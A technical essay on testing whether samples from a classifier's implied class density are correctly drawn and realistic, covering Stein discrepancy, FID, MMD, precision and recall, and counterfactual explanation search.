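Published settings are surprisingly easy to misread. Grathwohl and colleagues give the step size as 1 in one place and 2 in another, because only one of the two formulas halves it. Altmeyer and colleagues report a step size of 2, which means a multiplier of 1 in one of their formulas and 2 in another that squares the step size before halving it. To let someone else reproduce a set of samples, it helps to record:

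- the saved weights, and whether the chain climbed a class's logit, LSE or the class probability;
- the number that actually multiplies the gradient, the standard deviation of the noise, any schedule for changing them, and the resulting temperature;
- the scale of the inputs, since a multiplier of 1 with noise of 0.01 on pixels from −1 to 1 corresponds to 0.25 and 0.005 on pixels from 0 to 1;
- the starting distribution or the exact starting inputs, the random seeds, and the age of any chains taken from a buffer;
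- the number of steps at sampling time and in training;
- any clipping, whether it happened at every step or only at the end, and the treatment of categorical columns;
- how many samples the chains produced, and the rule for choosing which to show.

Choosing which samples to keep can matter as much as the sampler. Grathwohl and colleagues obtained their best Inception score, 8.76, by pooling five buffers and keeping the 10% of images with the highest class probabilities. Without that selection, the score was 7.79. On their synthetic datasets, Altmeyer and colleagues drew 50 samples and kept the 25 with the lowest energy, which shifts an already low-temperature sample further towards the peaks of the density.

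## Checking the samples against the model's own density

When a sampled 7 looks wrong, the implied class density may favour such images, or the sampler may have failed to draw from that density. Until we know which, we can't conclude much about the classifier. The tests below compare samples with p_θ(x|y), not with real images, so correctly drawn samples should pass even if the density models real images very badly.

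### Separate starts and longer runs

The easiest test of convergence is to run several chains from very different starting points, such as random noise, real 7s and real 1s, and track a quantity such as the target logit or the total ink. If its average differs more between chains than the variation within each chain would explain, at least some of the chains haven't converged.

Agreement between chains is weaker evidence, because they can all converge to the same wrong distribution. For example, when chains with the usual JEM settings sample from a standard normal, their samples have a hundredth of the correct standard deviation wherever the chains start, so the chains agree almost perfectly.

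Chains can also all miss the same region. Suppose the target density has two modes (separate peaks) at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Chains started at 2, 4 and 5 all settle around +3 and produce similar samples. If half the chains start on each side, they reach both modes, but the samples are split 50:50 even if 90% of the probability is around +3.

Another obvious test is to run the chains ten times longer and see whether the images change. The short-run faces that became oversaturated, for example, had clearly not come from the density. But the images can also stay the same because a chain is stuck in one mode. If the two modes have equal weight, a chain crossing between them has to pass through a point where the density is about 33 million times lower than at either peak. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing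 proportions*, ran Langevin sampling and three related samplers on a similar pair of modes for about 300,000 steps, and found it hard to reach the correct proportions with any of the four.

### Densities small enough to compute

With one or two input features, we can check the samples directly. We evaluate exp(f(x)[y]) at every point of a fine grid, divide each value by the sum, and compare the result with a histogram of the samples. A 200 by 200 grid needs only 40,000 evaluations of the network.

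For the "true" pair of logits from the one-dimensional example, this check quickly exposes a bad setting. On the grid, the implied density for "high" is a bell curve around 1, with 68% of its probability between 0 and 2. But nearly all the samples drawn with the JEM settings lie between 0.97 and 1.03.

A grid is impossible for images, since even two values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ points for a handwritten digit. The small case is useful for finding errors in the code and the temperature, but a sampler that passes it can still get stuck on images.

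### The kernel Stein discrepancy

*A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests* (Liu, Lee and Jordan, 2016) introduces a test that works in higher dimensions and doesn't need the normalizing constant Z. It uses only the samples and the gradient of the log density, which for an implied class density is the logit gradient, s(x) = ∇f(x)[y].

The test rests on Stein's identity. In one dimension, if x really comes from the density, then

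average of s(x)·g(x) + g′(x) = 0

for any smooth function g whose product with the density vanishes at the edges of the allowed range. For a standard normal, s(x) = −x. Choosing g(x) = x gives an average of 1 − x², which is zero only if the samples have a mean square of 1. Samples from the JEM settings have a mean square of 0.0001, so the average is 0.9999 and the test fails clearly.

One choice of g can miss a fault that another would catch. The kernel Stein discrepancy covers a large family of functions at once by comparing the samples in pairs. With a Gaussian kernel k = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)), the squared discrepancy is the average over pairs of

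u(x, x′) = k · [s(x)·s(x′) + (s(x) − s(x′))·(x − x′)/h² + d/h² − ‖x − x′‖²/h⁴]

where d is the number of input features and h, the bandwidth, sets how close two samples must be to affect each other. For a standard normal in one dimension with h = 1, this becomes

u(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) · [1 + xx′ − 2(x − x′)²]

A pair of samples contributes 1 if both are at 0, 10 if both are at 3, and about −1.08 if one is at −1 and the other is at 1. The contributions average zero for correct samples, 0.33 for samples with four times the right variance, and almost exactly 1 for samples from the JEM settings.

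With finitely many samples, the average won't be exactly zero even for a perfect sampler. Liu and colleagues therefore recompute it many times with random weights on the samples to see how large it could get by chance. They reject the samples if the observed value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. On mixtures of five bell curves, with 100 samples, their test did about as well as, or better than, classical tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

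This test assumes independent samples, but successive images from one chain are strongly dependent. One can either keep a single image from each of many chains or use a version of the test meant for dependent samples. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (Gao and Arias-Castro, 2026) provides software for both independent and dependent samples.

Pixel limits cause a more awkward problem because they can make Stein's identity fail. For the "plain" pair with inputs restricted to the range from −10 to 10, s(x) for "high" is 1 everywhere. With g(x) = 1, the average in Stein's identity is then 1 instead of 0, however good the samples are, because the density doesn't vanish at the upper limit. Images of digits have most of their pixels at a limit, so the ordinary test could reject a perfect sampler. Multiplying the kernel by a function that falls to zero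 at the limits fixes this but makes the test less sensitive there.

*Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) warns that the test's sensitivity can change substantially with the bandwidth h, and that kernel methods may lose power in high dimensions, where all the distances between samples become similar. Liu and colleagues set h to the median distance between the data points, which is a reasonable default. A rejection is still informative for images, but a pass alone would not reassure me.

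### Modes with the wrong weights

Even in one dimension, the Stein discrepancy can fail to detect that the samples miss a mode. Close to the mode at +3, the log density is the log of that mode's weight plus the log of its bell curve. The weight is constant, so it disappears from the gradient. Samples drawn only from this mode therefore pass almost perfectly, whether the missing mode holds 10% or 90% of the probability.

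Wenliang and Kanagawa measured how little the gradients differ using the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between two log-density gradients and also limits how large the Stein discrepancy can be. In one case, all the samples came from a mode with only 0.1% of the model's probability, yet the divergence was just 0.0000016. A sampler could therefore return only crossed 7s from a density that consists almost entirely of plain 7s, and the test might not detect it.

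Using more derivatives doesn't help, as *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows for second derivatives. Blurring can help, because it makes the modes overlap, and the gradient depends on their weights where they overlap. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) studies this effect in models that, unlike a classifier, learn gradients at many noise levels.

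Wenliang and Kanagawa suggest a substitute that needs no further training. They add noise to the samples, flatten the density by multiplying its gradient by a number below 1, and choose the number that gives the best match. If a mode is missing, a larger mismatch remains. This test detected missing modes better than the ordinary test but couldn't reliably identify the right proportions. It can't detect a bell curve with the wrong variance, which the ordinary test detects easily, so it makes sense to run both.

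### Estimating Z

Annealed importance sampling can, in principle, recover the weights of separate modes. It estimates Z_y, the total of exp(f(x)[y]) over all images, by moving gradually from a simple density q, such as uniform noise, to the implied class density. The intermediate log densities are (1 − β)·log q(x) + β·f(x)[y], up to a constant, with β rising from 0 to 1. Each chain goes through these steps:

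1. Draw an image from q.
2. Raise β slightly, and add the increase in β times f(x)[y] − log q(x) to a running total.
3. Move the image with a sampler for the new intermediate density.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

Each chain's weight is the exponential of its running total, and the average weight over many chains estimates Z_y. Weighting each final image by its chain's weight corrects the proportions between modes. The sampler in step 3 must leave each intermediate density unchanged, so Langevin steps need a Metropolis–Hastings correction and can't use the usual low-temperature settings.

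The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong in a single run. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the probability but only one chain in 1,000 reaches it. About 90% of the time, a run of 100 chains will miss that mode and put Z_y at roughly a tenth of its true value, and nothing in the weights will suggest a problem. Liu and colleagues tried the method with 1,000 intermediate steps on a model with 50 visible variables, small enough for exact calculation. It distinguished correct from altered models reasonably well, though less well than the Stein discrepancy. They didn't build a formal test on it because the size of its error is hard to know.

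For a JEM, a cruder estimate might be enough. Averaging exp(f(x)[y]) over random images should work fairly well if the logits are as flat as the sampler settings suggest. It would also test the suspicion that a correct sampler would return almost nothing but noise. If a photograph's logit is 5 above the log of that average, its density is about 150 times that of typical noise, which is far too little to make up for how rare photographs are among all possible images.

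### Average distance to the samples

The tests so far judge a set of samples. To judge a single counterfactual x′, Altmeyer and colleagues use a simpler score, which they call unfaithfulness:

unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ dist(x′, x̂ᵢ)

Here x̂₁ to x̂ₙ are SGLD samples from the implied density of the target class. Implausibility is the same average with real examples of the target class in place of the samples. Lower values are better for both. The distance is Euclidean by default and a measure of structural dissimilarity for images.

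The implausibility score adapts an earlier one that used the distance to the nearest real example. Altmeyer and colleagues take an average because the nearest example could itself be an outlier. Unfortunately, averaging rewards a counterfactual for being central, and the centre of a distribution can be empty. The score goes wrong in three simple cases, even with perfect reference samples and Euclidean distance:

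| Target density | Average score of a true sample | Score of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal in 100 dimensions | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Two equal modes at −3 and +3, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Thin ring of radius 1 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

In the 100-dimensional case, a true sample lies about 10 units from the centre and about 10·√2 units from other samples, because independent samples point in nearly perpendicular directions. The centre therefore gets a much better score, although only about four samples in a million fall within 7 units of it. One could defend this result because the centre has the highest density.

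That defence doesn't work for the two modes. The midpoint is 3 units from both, while a point at the peak of one mode is close to half of the samples and about 6 units from the other half. If the modes are extremely narrow, both points score 3. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the peak scores 3.2, so the midpoint, which has almost no samples near it, scores slightly better.

The ring matters because Altmeyer and colleagues include concentric circles among their synthetic datasets. Suppose a counterfactual has to move from an inner ring of radius 0.5 to an outer ring of radius 1. Its implausibility is about 1.15 at a radius of 0.75 and rises to 1.27 at the outer ring. Among counterfactuals that the classifier accepts, one that barely crossed the boundary would therefore score better than one that landed exactly on the data.

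*Conformal Counterfactual Explanations*, a set of draft notes on the same idea, first proposed comparing a set of counterfactuals with a set of model samples using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. It then suggested the average distance as one possible metric. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues report both measures of implausibility, which can disagree. On census data, their training method reduced the set-based score by 34% but the average-distance score by only 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

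### Reference samples from a cold sampler

Any error in the sampler that supplies the reference samples also affects the unfaithfulness score. In the 100-dimensional example, samples drawn with the JEM settings all lie about 0.1 units from the centre. The centre then scores 0.1, while a true sample scores about 10. The low temperature therefore makes a moderate bias in the score much larger.

If the chains reach only one of two modes, counterfactuals in the other mode score badly. For example, if all the reference samples are near +3, a counterfactual at −3 scores about 6, twice as bad as one at the empty midpoint.

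Small reference sets add to the problem. Altmeyer and colleagues drew ten samples for each counterfactual in their real-world datasets. If 10% of a density's 7s are crossed, 35% of ten-sample sets from even a perfect sampler would contain no crossed 7s. Altmeyer and colleagues report that using more samples made no substantial difference to their results. This is somewhat reassuring, but we would also expect it if a cold sampler kept returning similar images.

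Liu and colleagues show that a comparison can fail because its reference samples are poor. In their 50-variable model, they compared data with samples from chains run for 1,000 steps, but couldn't distinguish correct from altered models at all because the chains didn't represent the model. The same kind of comparison worked with enough exact samples.

The check is also somewhat circular. The counterfactual search that Altmeyer and colleagues propose penalises energy, which pushes the counterfactual towards a high target logit, and their nearly noiseless sampler climbs the same logit. A counterfactual may therefore score well partly because both procedures raise that logit.

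### What the score is still good for

Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say that distance-based scores may not suit every type of data, that someone has to choose the distance case by case, and that the field would benefit from universal metrics. They also note that computing unfaithfulness with SGLD requires gradients, which rules out classifiers such as decision trees. They don't discuss the empty centre or the effect of the low temperature on the score.

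The score is practical because it works for one counterfactual, whereas the Stein discrepancy needs a set, and because it puts faithfulness and plausibility on the same scale. If the target class forms one compact cluster and the counterfactuals start well outside it, a lower average distance usually means a better match. Using the same classifier and reference samples to compare methods also makes the results less arbitrary, so a large difference between methods is worth taking seriously.

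Reporting how the reference samples score against each other would help. In 100 dimensions, nearly all true samples score between 13 and 15, so a score of 10 is suspiciously good. These scores help less with the two modes, where about one true sample in six scores within 0.05 of the midpoint.

Comparing a point's target logit with those of reference samples catches both cases. It needs no distance measure, and Z_y cancels. In the 100-dimensional example, the samples' log densities average 50 below the peak with a standard deviation of about 7, so the centre's log density is far too high. In the two-mode example, true samples average 0.5 below the peak, while the midpoint is 17 below. The reference samples must be drawn at a temperature of 1, because a cold sampler would make the centre look typical.

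## Checking the samples against the data

Sampled 7s can pass every test against the network's own density and still look nothing like the 7s people write. This is hard to check because nobody has a formula for the data class density, only a collection of real 7s.

We can check many generative models directly by computing the average log density of real images held out of training, where a higher average means a better model. We can't compute this average for a classifier's implied class density because it includes the unknown constant Z_y. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore used scores computed from samples, but they concede that these samples are of limited use because they come from an approximation to the model.

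A single counterfactual is harder still to judge. Suppose we accept any image that is close enough to other real 7s, with the cutoff set so that 95% of real 7s pass. The test then rejects one real 7 in twenty, but a sampler that returns the same neat 7 every time always passes, although its distribution is badly wrong. We can only say how unusual a single image would be among real 7s, so we need a set of samples to compare distributions.

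We also have to compare the samples with the data separately for each class. If a network's samples for "7" were perfect 1s and its samples for "1" were perfect 7s, the pooled samples would still match the pooled data exactly.

### Means, covariances and 2,048 features

FID uses Inception-v3, a network trained on photographs, to turn each image into 2,048 features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of real (r) and generated (g) images:

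FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so no other difference between the distributions affects it. For example, suppose the real values of a feature have two equal modes at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9.25 gets a perfect score of zero, yet 38% of its values lie between −1.5 and 1.5, compared with only 0.1% of the real values.

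In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 other real photographs. Ordinary samplers don't optimize FID in this way, so the result shows that FID can fail to detect unrealistic images, but not how often it does.

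The 58.6 for real photographs reflects a more common problem, that FID depends heavily on the number of images. Chen compared separate sets of real CIFAR-10 images and got an FID of 121 with 200 images per set, 24.3 with 2,000 and 1.99 with 25,000. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so even perfect samples of one class would score far worse than the published figures for whole datasets. A per-class FID is only meaningful when compared with the FID between two real sets of the same size.

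A low FID doesn't guarantee much variety either. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random ImageNet training photographs, under 1% of the total, and got an FID of 4.13 against the full training set. The low score makes some sense because a random subset does represent the whole, but a program that only stored and returned those 10,000 photographs would score about as well as DAT's ImageNet classifiers.

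The choice of feature network matters too. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues found that Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of modern generators, and recommended a newer network, DINOv2. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), however, Inception features correctly indicated which training images were more useful for one of two classifiers, and there was no clear difference for the other. That comparison covered only two generator settings. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID's behaviour also depends on the reference dataset, and that changing the feature network or the distance doesn't remove this dependence.

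For handwritten digits, features from a separately trained digit classifier seem more relevant than features learned from photographs. The features should not come from the classifier under test, because the check would then depend on the same classifier that produced the samples.

### JEM's inception score and the best tenth

The inception score uses no real images for comparison. A fixed network predicts a label distribution p(y|x) for each generated image, and p(y) is the average of these distributions:

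inception score = exp(average over images of Σ_y p(y|x) · log(p(y|x) / p(y)))

The score is high when each prediction is confident and the predicted labels vary from image to image. If ten classes are equally common and the classifier is certain of every label, the score is 10, even if the generator makes only one distinct image per class. The score is useless for samples of a single class. Perfect 7s, for example, all get the same label, so p(y|x) equals p(y) and the score is 1, its lowest possible value.

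Grathwohl and colleagues show that a model's score can depend heavily on how it is computed. One published program gave JEM an inception score of 8.76 on CIFAR-10, and another gave it 7.13. That difference is several times larger than the gap between 8.76 and the scores of the three strongest rival models in their comparison, which ranged from 8.3 to 8.91. FID can also vary. An earlier paper reported an FID of 48.9 for Glow, another model that both classifies and generates, but the official FID program gave it 107.

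The 8.76 is also partly due to the selection described earlier, which kept only the most confident tenth of the samples. Grathwohl and colleagues found that keeping confident samples improved FID as well, but keeping those with the highest p_θ(x) didn't necessarily help. They suspect this reflects faults in the scores more than real differences in quality. The FID of 38.4 appears to come from the same selection. If so, and if Knopov scored the whole buffer, the selection could explain part of the six-point gap between the original JEM and Knopov's copies.

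Keeping only the samples with the highest classifier confidence can easily remove variety. Suppose a sampler returns 900 plain 7s and 100 crossed ones, matching the true proportions, and the classifier is slightly more confident about plain 7s. The most confident tenth then contains 100 plain 7s and no crossed ones. The images look cleaner and the average confidence is higher, but the sample no longer matches the true proportions.

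### Precision and recall

Precision and recall separate the two kinds of fault. Around each real image, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches the image's k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. Do the same around each generated image. Then

- precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball;
- recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball.

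Low precision means that many samples are unlike anything real, and low recall means that the samples leave out part of the data. Chen measured both for StyleGAN2-ADA, a generator of faces, while drawing its input noise from a progressively narrower range. This makes the faces more typical and less varied, much like keeping only the most confident samples. Measured against faces from the unrestricted generator, precision rose from 0.82 to 0.96 and recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Precision alone would therefore have suggested an improvement. In this case FID also worsened, rising from 6 to 58.

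Recall would help less in the example with the 7s. Only 10% of real 7s have a crossbar, so losing every crossed 7 can lower recall by at most ten percentage points.

The balls can extend far beyond the data, so precision and recall can miss differences between the samples and the data. Vashist and colleagues draw two different pentagons of points for which precision and recall are both perfect and the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, is zero. They also added noise to the compressed codes of 5,000 photographs from the web until the damage was visible, and precision and recall stayed at 1.00 throughout.

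The noise experiment is a somewhat unfair test of precision, because each damaged photograph's original was in the reference set and the damaged copy only had to stay inside the ball around it. But the same thing can happen with counterfactuals. Suppose faint static makes the classifier label a 9 as a 7. If the reference set includes the original 9, the altered image will count as realistic, so the set should contain only real 7s.

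Vashist and colleagues propose averaging the distances directly, without the balls. Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. In the noise experiment, the fidelity distance rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. These distances also avoid the empty-centre problem of the average-distance scores. However, an exact copy of a real image gets a perfect fidelity of zero, so the measure doesn't penalise copying.

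Researchers disagree on how such scores should change with sample size. Vashist and colleagues think coverage should improve with more samples from the same distribution, and they criticise recall for staying near 0.5 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 50,000 real photographs. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, want scores to stabilise at about 1,000 data points. The second view seems better for comparing distributions, since drawing more samples doesn't change the density. At least with distance-based coverage, every method has to supply the same number of samples.

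Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores on simple artificial problems, and every score failed on many of them. They conclude that none is suitable for judging whether a model is good in absolute terms, rather than better than another model. The photographs in the previous paragraph illustrate this, because their precision was only 0.51 even though all were real.

Two of the failures matter particularly for tables. No score reliably detected a large difference in one column when many other columns matched, and none reliably distinguished whole numbers from similar continuous values. A set of sampled loan applicants could therefore have impossible incomes, or ages such as 37.4, and still score well.

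### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares sets through the similarity k of pairs of images. Its squared value is

MMD² = average k over real pairs + average k over generated pairs − 2 · average k over mixed pairs

If the two sets have the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar as the others on average and the result is zero. A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel

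k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2ℓ²))

where the length ℓ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues use ℓ = 0.5 for all their datasets. Two points 0.5 apart then have a similarity of 0.61, which works well for synthetic data with two features. At a distance of 2 the similarity is already down to 0.0003.

Images of digits are much further apart. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 10 between two different digits is ordinary, since over 784 pixels it means a typical difference of only 0.36 per pixel. The similarity at that distance is exp(−100/0.5), or e⁻²⁰⁰, which is about 10⁻⁸⁷. All three averages are therefore practically zero, and so is MMD², whether the generated images are perfect 7s or static. Only near-duplicates contribute, so in raw pixel space this statistic mostly detects repetition. If a cold sampler returned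 the same image every time, for example, the average over generated pairs would be 1.

Altmeyer and colleagues note that with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This holds when the MMD is computed from the exact distributions, but an estimate from a finite sample can be close to zero even when they are very different. Their results are consistent with this. On concentric circles, their training method reduced the MMD by 94%, with a standard error of 7 points. On MNIST, the measured change was a 70% increase, but the standard error was 218 points, too large to tell whether the method raises or lowers the MMD.

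Setting ℓ to the median distance between images helps the kernel distinguish between distances. With ℓ = 10, for example, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.38 at 14. To test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, one can pool the two sets, shuffle the labels "real" and "generated", and recompute the statistic, say 499 times. The p-value is then (1 + k)/500, where k is the number of shuffled results at least as large as the original. This test, like the kernel Stein test, requires independent samples.

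Another option is the kernel inception distance (KID), which is MMD computed on Inception features with a cubic kernel. Unlike FID, KID is unbiased even for small sets, so it is the better choice for single classes. But it can't distinguish distributions whose features have the same means, covariances and third-order moments, and Chen's noise images also got good KID scores.

### A fresh classifier

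We can also train a new network to distinguish the real images (labeled 0) from the samples (labeled 1), using part of the collection for training and the rest to measure accuracy. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 test images, half of them real, it would then exceed about 52.6% by chance only one time in twenty.

Unlike the fixed scores, the new classifier can learn whatever difference exists between the samples and the real images. The images it classifies most confidently also show where to look for it. But the difference may be trivial. The background of a scanned digit is uniform, while the usual JEM settings leave faint noise on every sample. A classifier could reach nearly 100% accuracy from the background alone, even though nobody would see the noise. Adding the same noise to the real images removes this clue.

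A test can miss real differences when data are scarce. To measure how often each method detected a difference, Chen altered 200 feature vectors from real CIFAR-10 images in a controlled way and compared them with 200 unaltered ones. Each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a detection rate near 5% means the method was no better than guessing.

| Change | FID | KID | Recall | Coverage | Fresh classifier | ZID |
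|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 8% | 6% | 68% | 18% | 3% | 97% |
| Random noise added | 7% | 7% | 26% | 39% | 5% | 68% |
| Average shifted | 67% | 97% | 5% | 10% | 11% | 91% |
| Two of ten classes removed | 93% | 88% | 10% | 86% | 15% | 85% |

Coverage here means the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. Chen's own method, ZID, combines six statistics based on pairwise similarity. It did well on all four changes, but Chen chose the kinds of change, and nobody else seems to have tested the method yet.

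Recall is meant to find missing parts of the data, so it is surprising that it nearly always failed to detect the removal of two whole classes. FID and KID detected the removal but not the reduced spread, which is the fault we would expect from a cold sampler. The fresh classifier did badly throughout, but it was a small network trained on fewer than 200 examples of each kind. A larger one trained on thousands of images could do much better.

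### Copies and human judgement

Samples can also match the data too closely. A density with a sharp peak at every training image would produce excellent 7s, but they would all be copies of training images. FID and KID are little help in detecting this. When Chen replaced up to half of a set of real feature vectors with slightly altered copies, keeping the mean and covariance fixed, neither score showed any clear relation to the number of copies.

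Comparing each sample's distance to its nearest training image with the same distance for real images outside the training set can reveal copying. If the samples are clearly closer, the sampler is probably reproducing training images. Measuring distances in both pixels and features helps, because a copied digit shifted sideways by two pixels can look new in pixel space. Sampling that starts from real examples will often fail this test because the chains barely moved.

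People remain the best judges of some faults. Anyone would reject Chen's noise images immediately. A fair test should show judges a random selection of generated images mixed with real ones and ask them to guess which are real. The judges should also name the digit in each image, because an image meant to be a 7 may look real but still be a 9 with faint static.

People are much worse at noticing what is missing. A small picture grid can also lack crossed 7s by chance, as can a small reference set. If 10% of real 7s are crossed, none will appear in about 12% of grids with 20 correct samples and about 0.5% of grids with 50.

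### Density on images from elsewhere

One popular check needs no samples. A good density should be higher for real images of the same kind as the training images than for other images, and we can compare the densities without knowing Z. Both passes and failures are hard to interpret, however.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied networks whose densities can be calculated exactly, so poor sampling or an unknown Z can't explain their results. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes, for example by laying a half-transparent cat over a truck. All the blends from 1,179 pairs exceeded a density threshold that only 78.6% of real test photographs exceeded. On average the blends had a slightly higher density than the originals.

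The same kind of network worked well on MNIST. The density fell between the two digits, and every blend stayed above the threshold for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. When Fetaya and colleagues put the digits on photographic backgrounds, the network still classified 98% of them correctly, but it gave blended images a high density too. Success on plain digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

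They suspect the cause is the usual training objective, maximum likelihood, which heavily penalises low density on real images but hardly penalises probability placed elsewhere. A model that puts 1% of its probability on blends lowers its average log density by only about 0.01.

The class label has a similarly small effect. With ten classes, ignoring it completely lowers the log density of an image by at most log 10, or about 2.3, while the log density itself runs into the thousands. A gap of about 14 between the log densities for the right and wrong classes is enough for 99.999% confidence. So a photograph paired with the wrong label doesn't stand out, and a high density for an image is almost no evidence that it belongs to the class.

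JEMs seemed to do better. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM consistently gave CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than outside images. When the density was used to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, its AUROC was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Using JEM's largest class probability instead raised the AUROC to 0.89, and using an ordinary classifier's raised it to 0.93.

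Knopov's two runs with the standard sampler suggest that the 0.67 was partly luck. In one run, the AUROC was 0.42 at epoch 85, 0.57 at epoch 105 and 0.50 at epoch 115, while accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The dataset with the higher average density switched between CIFAR-10 and SVHN four times over the seven checkpoints Knopov examined. In the other run, which differed only in its random seed, the AUROC rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

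The differences behind these reversals are small, with average LSE differing by at most 0.24. Knopov recommends using at least two seeds to judge a JEM on outside data. Checking several saved versions of each run would also make sense, since the conclusion could depend on whether training stopped at epoch 105 or 115.

### A small test plan

The check for each class uses samples drawn from separate chains, without selection among them, and two groups of real examples of the same class. Each real group is as large as the group of samples and is kept out of training. The samples are compared with one real group, and then the two real groups are compared with each other, which gives the score to expect from a perfect sampler.

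| Purpose | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | People label at least 50 random samples per class, mixed with real images | Check every row for invalid categories, impossible values and fractions in whole-number columns, then compare each column separately |
| Scale for distances | Features from a separate network suited to the images | Numerical columns rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the real data, with a 0-or-1 column for each category |
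| Realism and variety | Nearest-neighbour distances in both directions | The same |
| Overall difference | MMD with the median distance as ℓ, and a shuffling test | The same |
| Anything else | A fresh image classifier | A fresh classifier, such as a set of decision trees |
| Copying | Distance to the training images, compared with unused real images | The same, with training rows |

Räisä and colleagues used this scaling for tables, and it prevents a change of units from affecting the scores. FID is worth adding only for comparison with published results, and that comparison requires the same program and number of images.

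These results need to be read together with those of the tests against the model's own density:

| Samples match the model | Samples match the data | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The implied class density is close to the data class density, as far as these tests can detect |
| Yes | No | The density is wrong, and a better sampler won't improve the images |
| No | Yes | The realism probably comes from the starting points, the stopping time or selection, and is weak evidence about the density |
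| No | No | The sampler needs fixing before anyone can judge the density |

When the samples don't match the data, the separate checks help find the reason. If each sample is close to a real image but many real images have no sample nearby, the samples lack variety, and the temperature and any selection are the first things to check. If every real image has samples nearby but many samples are far from any real image, the samples are too spread out. If only the fresh classifier detects a difference, that difference may just be leftover noise.

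## Searching for a counterfactual from a given input

A sampled 7 only has to be typical of 7s. A counterfactual also has to stay close to one particular 9, and these aims pull in different directions. One way to write down the compromise is to multiply the implied class density by a penalty for distance:

p_θ(x′|y⁺) · exp(−λ · d(x, x′))

With λ = 0, this is the density SGLD is meant to sample from. As λ grows, the peak moves back towards the factual x. In the one-dimensional example with the "true" logits, suppose the factual is −1, the most typical "low" input, and the target is "high". With squared distance, the peak is at 0.33 when λ is 0.25, but at −0.33 when λ is 1. The classifier still labels −0.33 as "low", so it isn't a counterfactual. Search methods therefore include a separate term for the prediction. They differ mainly in how they make the result realistic.

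### Distance alone

The basic search of Wachter and colleagues has no term for realism, and its result depends on when it stops. If it stops as soon as the target class reaches 50%, it returns an ambiguous input on the decision boundary. When Altmeyer and colleagues compared several methods, they instead ran each search until its gradient was close to zero. They also gave the distance penalty a small weight, with λ = 0.1 for tabular data and 0.01 for handwritten digits.

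In the one-dimensional example, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of distance, a search that starts at −1 crosses the boundary at 0 and ends at 1.47, where the probability of "high" is 95%. This is a plausible "high" input, but only because the search can move along just one dimension. With 784 pixels, the search can reach the same 95% by adding faint static to the image.

### The classifier's own certainty

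Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, use the classifier's certainty to judge whether a counterfactual is realistic. They also want it to be unambiguous. For example, a 9 turned into a 4 could fail because it doesn't look like a digit anyone would write, or because it looks as much like a 9 as a 4.

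They link these faults to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and should be high for inputs unlike the training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, for example where real 4s and 9s look alike.

To estimate both, they train an ensemble of networks and average the class probabilities. The entropy of this average is low only if the networks are confident and agree with each other. It falls to zero when one class has a probability of one, and if that class is the target, the cross-entropy is zero there too. Schut and colleagues conclude that minimising the ensemble's cross-entropy is enough, and drop the entropy term. Their search adapts an adversarial attack:

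1. Start at the factual, and compute how the average loss changes with each pixel.
2. Pick the pixel with the largest effect, leaving out any that the search has already changed a set number of times.
3. Change it by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat until the average probability of the target class passes a threshold.

Changing one pixel at a time tends to keep the number of altered pixels small, so the objective needs no distance penalty.

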